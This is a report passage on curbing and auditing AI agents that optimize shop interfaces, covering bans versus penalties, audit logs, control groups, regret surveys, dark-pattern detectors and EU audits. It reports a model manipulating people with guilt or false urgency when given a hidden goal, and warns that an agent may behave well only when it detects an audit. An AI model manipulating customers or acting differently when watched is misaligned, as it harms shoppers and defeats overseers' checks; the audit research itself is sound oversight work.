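A ban is appropriate when the chain can define a practice in advance, software can detect it, and honest uses are rare. False claims about price, stock or time fit this description well. A ban is also better when regret is a poor guide, for example because people don't know they have bought something, as happened with Luguri and Strahilevitz's trick question.

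A penalty is appropriate when the same change can help or harm depending on how far it goes. A reminder that a voucher is about to expire is useful, but sending it ten times is a nuisance. A store has to put some distance between the milk and the eggs, though it can put too much. A chain that banned every countdown would also stop its bakery from telling customers that bread is half price until closing time. In these cases the agent can look for a good balance, provided the survey measures annoyance and regret reasonably well.

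The chain will probably need to prohibit false claims and unequal effort, and also penalize regret for everything those rules allow. If it wants the agent to plan for next month's sales, it should also remove the gains from changing customers' habits from the agent's reward, or at least withhold the purchase histories that reveal which customers are easiest to change. Written norms are worth adding for a language-model agent because they may prevent tricks the rules don't cover, but the evidence is too weak to rely on them alone.

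### Whether operators will accept the cost

A manager could object to the cost. Choosing the signs over the timer gives up $0.60 a visit, or $12,000 a week in a supermarket with 20,000 visits.

Refunds could wipe out much of that money. If everyone who regrets a purchase gets a one-tap refund, the timer brings in $0.40 a visit and the signs $0.35, so the difference shrinks to $1,000 a week. The timer may also drive people away. The average visit is worth $41.00 with the timer and $40.40 with the signs, so losing about 1.5 percent of visits would erase the timer's advantage even without refunds. That is roughly 300 visits a week, a small enough drop that a manager could attribute it to the weather.

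It is harder to say how much honesty reduces sales in practice. Tannenbaum gives one comparison, from a benchmark with simulated customers. Javo scored 7.01 out of 10 for selling, and a version trained without examples of the rules scored 7.13, a difference within the margin of error. Javo also followed store policy better, completing 73 percent of a set of retail tasks against the other version's 58 percent. Rules against lying may therefore do very little to reduce a sales agent's performance. Penalizing changes in people's preferences could reduce it much more, judging by the 30 percent drop in engagement in Carroll, Dragan and colleagues' simulation.

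Neither result shows what happens over several years. Honest shops may eventually earn more because their customers trust them and come back, but Javo's trial lasted only five months and included no dishonest agent for comparison. A gym that makes it hard to cancel can also profit for a long time from members who want to quit.

The objection is weakest against the limit on the false timer, because the chain had no right to revenue from an unlawful practice. It is stronger against limits on lawful practices, such as a discount that really ends after five minutes. A chain that gives these up alone may lose sales to a rival that doesn't. Unless customers notice the difference and care, that chain has a good commercial reason to want the same limits imposed on everyone.

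## How to audit an optimized space or interface

Limits that apply to every chain help only if someone can check which chains follow them. A chain that sets its own limits needs the same check, since its agent may follow every rule and still find a trick that no rule covers. The auditor could be a regulator, an outside firm or a team within the chain that doesn't report to whoever runs the agent. Any of them would need the agent's records and enough real customers to run an experiment.

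### Reading the objective and the log

The auditor begins with the objective. This is quick for the supermarket's agent, because the chain asked only for spending per visit. With a more careful operator, the auditor also checks how far into the future the reward counts outcomes, how much weight it gives to regretted purchases, and whether the agent can influence the survey that measures them. If the agent is a language model, its instructions and its own notes are also part of the objective.

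The auditor should next check that the software allows only the permitted actions, by trying to break the rules on a test copy of the app. For example, the auditor could request a countdown that restarts or an offer that takes two taps to refuse. Reading the list of permitted actions isn't enough, because the software may not enforce it.

The log takes the longest. The manager saw only the changes the agent kept, but the auditor also needs the ones it rejected. Suppose the agent tried two labels for olive oil. One showed the price per litre in large type, and sales fell by 1 percent. The other made the price hard to read, and sales rose by 3 percent. A list of kept changes would include only the confusing label, which might look like careless design. The full log shows that the agent had a clear label and dropped it because sales fell, which is the kind of comparison an auditor needs to apply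 Klenk's account.

Customers also saw the versions the agent rejected. If the agent showed a false countdown to 2,000 people and dropped it because sales didn't rise, the countdown still misled everyone who believed it.

The number of trials also matters. If the agent tests 400 useless changes and keeps any whose apparent gain would arise by chance at most one time in twenty, it will keep about 20 of them. So the auditor shouldn't look for a hidden weakness behind every change the agent kept.

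### Comparing visitors with a neutral setting

The auditor can't tell from the log how the changes affected shoppers, so a random group of customers is kept free of the agent's changes. This is easy on the app, where a random 5 percent of users see a plain checkout screen with an unchecked magazine box, no countdown and no personal offers. Even if the chain lost all the extra money the agent brings in from these users, the loss would be about $2,400 of the extra $48,000 a week in each supermarket.

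Shelf layouts and music are harder to audit because everyone in the shop gets the same ones. The auditor has to randomize whole evenings or branches, so the number of evenings or branches limits the evidence more than the number of shoppers does. Silence and the old playlist are both defensible as the neutral setting, so a careful auditor tests both and reports whether the result depends on which one is used.

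The auditor should find out what people believe as well as what they spend, since the agent already measured spending. To test whether slow music makes shoppers lose track of time, staff could hand out time-stamped tickets at the door and ask people at the exit how long they think they have been inside. If shoppers underestimate their visit by two minutes in silence and six minutes with slow music, the music causes a false belief. If their errors are the same, one of the main reasons for calling the music manipulative no longer applies.

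For a stricter test, the auditor can ask volunteers to buy ten listed items and nothing else, then check their receipts. Any unlisted purchase, such as a recipe magazine, is a mistake, even if the volunteer normally likes recipes. Kugler and Strahilevitz's privacy experiment used the same idea.

### Telling some visitors, and asking others later

The auditor then tells a random half of visitors about the influence. Beside the magazine, the screen might say, "We ticked this box because more people buy the magazine when it is ticked." The auditor records whether these visitors choose differently from the other half and whether they object, for example by using a button that turns off all pre-ticked offers. The auditor records objections as well as choices because someone may keep the magazine and still dislike how the shop sold it.

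Earlier experiments often didn't show whether people had taken in the disclosure. Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people while designing their warnings about manipulative chatbots. These people noticed short labels attached to the message they were reading, but rarely used a side panel that listed all the evidence. This suggests that a shop should put its disclosure next to the choice it concerns. To check whether shoppers took it in, the auditor should ask them afterwards what was in it.

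A week later, the auditor gets considered judgments from both the optimized and the neutral group by asking the refund question described earlier, on a screen the agent can't control. Regret is an imperfect sign, so the difference between the groups matters more than the level in either.

#### How many people the survey needs

Suppose 5 percent of customers regret a purchase in the neutral setting, and the auditor wants to detect a rise to 7 percent. With 80 percent power (an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise of that size) and the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of people in each group is about

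(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93] / (0.07 − 0.05)² ≈ 2,200.

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. The two products measure how much the answers vary by chance in each group.

If the concern is a particular tenth of customers, such as those who buy sweets after weeks without any, each group needs 2,200 of them. A survey of customers in general would need about 22,000 people per group to include that many. Comparing only the overall averages would take about 190,000 per group, because a 2-point rise among a tenth of customers moves the average only from 5.0 to 5.2 percent. An auditor who can identify the tenth from purchase histories should invite only them, which reduces the total to 4,400.

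These figures are the number of replies needed, so if a third of people reply, the auditor must invite three times as many. Those who reply may also differ from those who don't.

### Counting the effort and finding who pays

An auditor can compare the effort of accepting and refusing without statistics, by counting the taps, screens and seconds each takes. The same count works for joining and leaving. The magazine box and the gym's membership would both fail this test. Timing real customers, including some who rarely use apps, is more informative than timing a designer who already knows where the button is.

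Finally, the auditor checks which customers the agent's gains come from. The average gain is $2.40 a visit. If a tenth of customers supply $1.80 of that, they each spend $18 more per visit, while everyone else spends about 67 cents more. A gain this concentrated may mean the agent has found people who struggle to refuse. It may also have a harmless cause, such as a new filter that lets people with allergies shop there properly for the first time. The auditor can tell these apart by comparing refunds and later judgments within the group.

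The auditor has to define the groups from records made before the trial. If the auditor picks out whoever spent most during the trial, the gains will look concentrated even if they were random. Searching many groups can also produce false positives. With 20 separate groups and no real effects, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one looks significant. Correcting for this nearly doubles the number of people needed in each group.

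| Test | Whose concern it addresses | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Objective, permissions and full log | Klenk and Baron: whether anyone cared about informing shoppers | Whether shoppers were misled or harmed |
| Random comparison with a neutral setting | Noggle, if it measures beliefs as well as sales | Whether people mind that their choices changed |
| Disclosure | Susser and colleagues, and Strudler | Influences that work just as well in the open |
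| Later judgments | Thaler and Sunstein | Forgotten purchases, and tastes the shop has changed |
| Effort of accepting and refusing | Those who object to pressure | False claims, which take no effort to believe |
| Source of the gains | Helberger and colleagues | Harm spread thinly, or falling on rival suppliers |

Cohen, who treats manipulation as a matter of degree, would want all six results. An auditor with a small budget should start with the log and the tap counts, which are cheap, and run experiments only on the changes that look doubtful.

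### What automated detectors find

Software can check far more screens than people can. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand, 2026) describes the most demanding recent trial, in which an AI agent used a web browser to visit the sites of 456 data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. Californians have a right to see the data these companies hold on them, and the agent followed the steps for requesting it, stopping just before submission.

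Two people first labeled the dark patterns on a sample of 100 of these sites. They agreed only moderately until they discussed their differences, so the labels used to test the agent involved judgment. Measured against those labels, the best version of the agent was right in 88 percent of the cases it flagged, and it found 74 percent of the dark patterns present. It found 91 percent of unnecessary steps but only 40.5 percent of hidden information.

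The agent also failed to complete about a fifth of the request processes on the remaining sites, often because of browser crashes or tests designed to block bots. If the sites where it failed had as many dark patterns as the others, the agent would have caught about 59 percent overall, and about a third of the hidden information. A report of no dark patterns from such a tool is therefore weak evidence that a site has none.

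Telling the agent to act as an auditor made it find more dark patterns but raise more false alarms. Adding worked examples to the instructions raised its precision, the share of flagged cases that were real dark patterns, from 50 to 80 percent.

Dark-pattern detectors do better when everything is on one screen. *When the Abyss Looks Back* (2026) reports up to 99 percent accuracy for some designs in cookie banners. The detector in *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces* (2026) found 88 percent of dark patterns, and its misses included designs several clicks into a site. It also flagged some legitimate but pushy marketing.

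An AI auditor may fall for the tricks it is meant to report, since dark patterns steer web agents too. *DECEPTICON* (2025) tested language models as detectors. They spotted a dark pattern at some point in at least 63 percent of tasks, but judged only 32 to 71 percent of individual steps correctly.

For a regulator, a flagged screen is a lead. A detector can report that the magazine box is ticked, but a person still has to decide whether the chain has broken a rule. The title of an interview study with regulators, *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law* (2026), reflects this gap between detecting a design and establishing a violation.

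### Simulated customers

An outsider can also test personalization without the chain's help by creating simulated accounts. Suppose an auditor sets up 50 pairs of app accounts with the same purchases. One account in each pair then stops buying sweets for three weeks. If the late-evening chocolate offer appears for 40 of the accounts that stopped and 2 of the accounts that didn't, the pause in buying sweets almost certainly triggers the offer.

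Mathur's team crawled shopping sites and Sun and colleagues visited data brokers, both using software in place of a human visitor. Giving a simulated account a history takes more work, and for a supermarket it means buying real groceries. Auditors can use simulated accounts to see what the system shows, but not whether an offer changes anyone's habits, because the accounts have no cravings.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reviews four official audit reports on social media platforms and argues for testing the platforms' algorithms in addition to the audits the law already requires.

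### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) studied the first audits of 19 services. The auditors had no standards to follow, unlike financial auditors, whose standards developed over decades. The platforms also reported their figures in different formats.

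The audit results on interface design look encouraging. According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), negative opinions on Article 25, the ban on manipulative design, fell from about 26 percent in the first round to 5 percent in the second. That 5 percent was a single platform, faulted by its auditor for infinite scrolling and time-limited offers. Half the second-round opinions were fully positive, 30 percent were positive with comments, and in 15 percent the auditor couldn't reach a conclusion. KPMG audits platforms itself, so it has an interest in showing that audits work.

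The improvement may reflect changes in paperwork more than changes for users. The comments were often requests for platforms to document their policies and internal checks on new features. Checking those documents is like reading the supermarket's rulebook without looking at its log or its customers. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) also found that auditors were reluctant to interpret the law or properly assess the risks from recommender systems.

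The platforms also choose their auditors. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one to give negative opinions on a platform's compliance with its duties to assess and reduce risks to society. X declined to follow its recommendations and replaced it with BDO, which withheld an opinion wherever the European Commission was investigating. Auditors fear that the Commission may later contradict them, but withholding opinions leaves the audit without a conclusion in the areas where the Commission suspects a problem.

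Regulators could reduce auditors' dependence on the platforms they audit by assigning the auditors and collecting the fee themselves, or by making platforms change auditors on a fixed schedule. Albert notes that some other EU audit rules already require rotation.

According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the Commission added ChatGPT to the services under the act's strictest rules in August 2026, so OpenAI will have to commission audits too. A third round of risk reports appeared late in the year. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a public library that lets people search the reports with an AI assistant and trace each answer to a page.

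### Developers' tests on people

Some AI developers test whether a model can manipulate people before an operator deploys it. Google DeepMind ran one of the largest such tests on Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. The model secretly promoted one side, while a comparison group read cards that favoured one side.

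In one version, the model was told to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. In another, it had only the hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive. The team counted the tactics in replies on public policy and found them in 30.3 percent of replies in the first version and 8.8 percent in the second. So a goal alone produced some manipulation, as the goal of higher sales did in the shop pages that language models wrote.

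Using more manipulative tactics didn't reliably change more people's minds. On policy, both versions moved people more than the cards did on several measures, and the two didn't differ significantly. On investments, both also got more people to stake part of a bonus. On supplements, the version without instructions to manipulate strengthened people's existing preferences less than the cards did. Conversations that appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to change beliefs, perhaps because people noticed the pressure.

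An auditor who only counts suspicious phrases may miss the influence that works. Measuring whether people changed their minds isn't enough either, because good arguments change minds too. Akbulut and colleagues measure both, but they didn't ask people weeks later whether they still endorsed their choices, which would have helped show whether the changes were harmful.

The results also varied by subject and country, with India differing from the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. A chain therefore can't assume that a model that did well in a developer's public policy test will sell groceries fairly. The test can help the chain choose a model, but the chain still has to audit its own shop.

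### Obstacles, and what an auditor can do about them

#### The setting changes during the audit

A survey of 44,000 orders would take about nine weeks at a branch with 5,000 app orders a week, and by then the agent may have replaced every screen. The chain can speed this up by pooling orders from its 500 branches. It can also freeze a copy of the agent's current settings and use it for a random share of customers until the audit ends.

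A finding about last month's screens may still be out of date. The best answer is to keep the neutral group permanently and repeat the comparison every month, so the audit covers what the agent is doing now.

#### Everyone sees something different

Carroll and colleagues point out that when firms tailor messages to each person, they may produce too many versions to monitor or even recover later. The legal test of how a reasonable person would react is also hard to apply to a message written for one customer at one moment.

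An auditor can check a random sample of sessions instead of every version, as long as the chain saves exactly what those customers saw. If a bad screen appears in one session in 500, a sample of 1,500 sessions has a 95 percent chance of including it at least once. The auditor can also replay a saved session with one fact changed, such as the customer's gap in buying sweets, and see whether the offer disappears.

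#### A physical shop keeps no record

Auditors can't reload a shop's past shelf layout, but the chain can store the instructions its AI agent gave for the shelves, along with the playlists, the lighting settings and a nightly photograph of each aisle. Auditors can then visit unannounced to check that the records match the shop.

*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) notes that audit logs improve accountability but can harm privacy. An auditor mostly needs information about the shop, so the chain can keep full records of its shelves and only short-lived or anonymous data about shoppers.

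If the chain puts its agent in a robot that greets customers, it should audit the robot on the shop floor, because tests on a screen are a poor substitute. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people sometimes find a robot in the room more persuasive than the same character on a screen, though the findings on trust are mixed.

#### The firm holds the data

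Only the operator can randomly assign its customers to different designs or give auditors access to its log. Disclosing only part of a system may not help much. When Twitter published parts of its recommendation code, it left out the trained models, which Carroll and colleagues consider the most important part for detecting manipulation.

Outsiders can still count taps, send simulated customers and ask volunteers to shop from a list. For other tests, the law has to either give auditors access or put the burden of proof on the firm. If a chain must show that its agent's gains don't come from regretted purchases, it can no longer protect itself by refusing to survey customers about regret.

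#### The model notices the test

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. Unlike a bandit algorithm, which can't recognize an audit, a language-model agent might behave well only while it infers that it is being checked. An agent with access to the shop's email, such as Luna, could read the auditor's announcement.

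The strongest protection is to examine what the agent did with real customers in weeks that nobody had marked as a test. The auditor can compare those records with the agent's behaviour in an announced trial, and a large difference would itself be a serious finding. This works only if the agent can't edit its own log and the chain keeps messages about the audit away from it. Relying on these records also means that some customers meet a harmful design before anyone detects it, so an operator should start a new agent in a few branches and offer everyone one-tap refunds.
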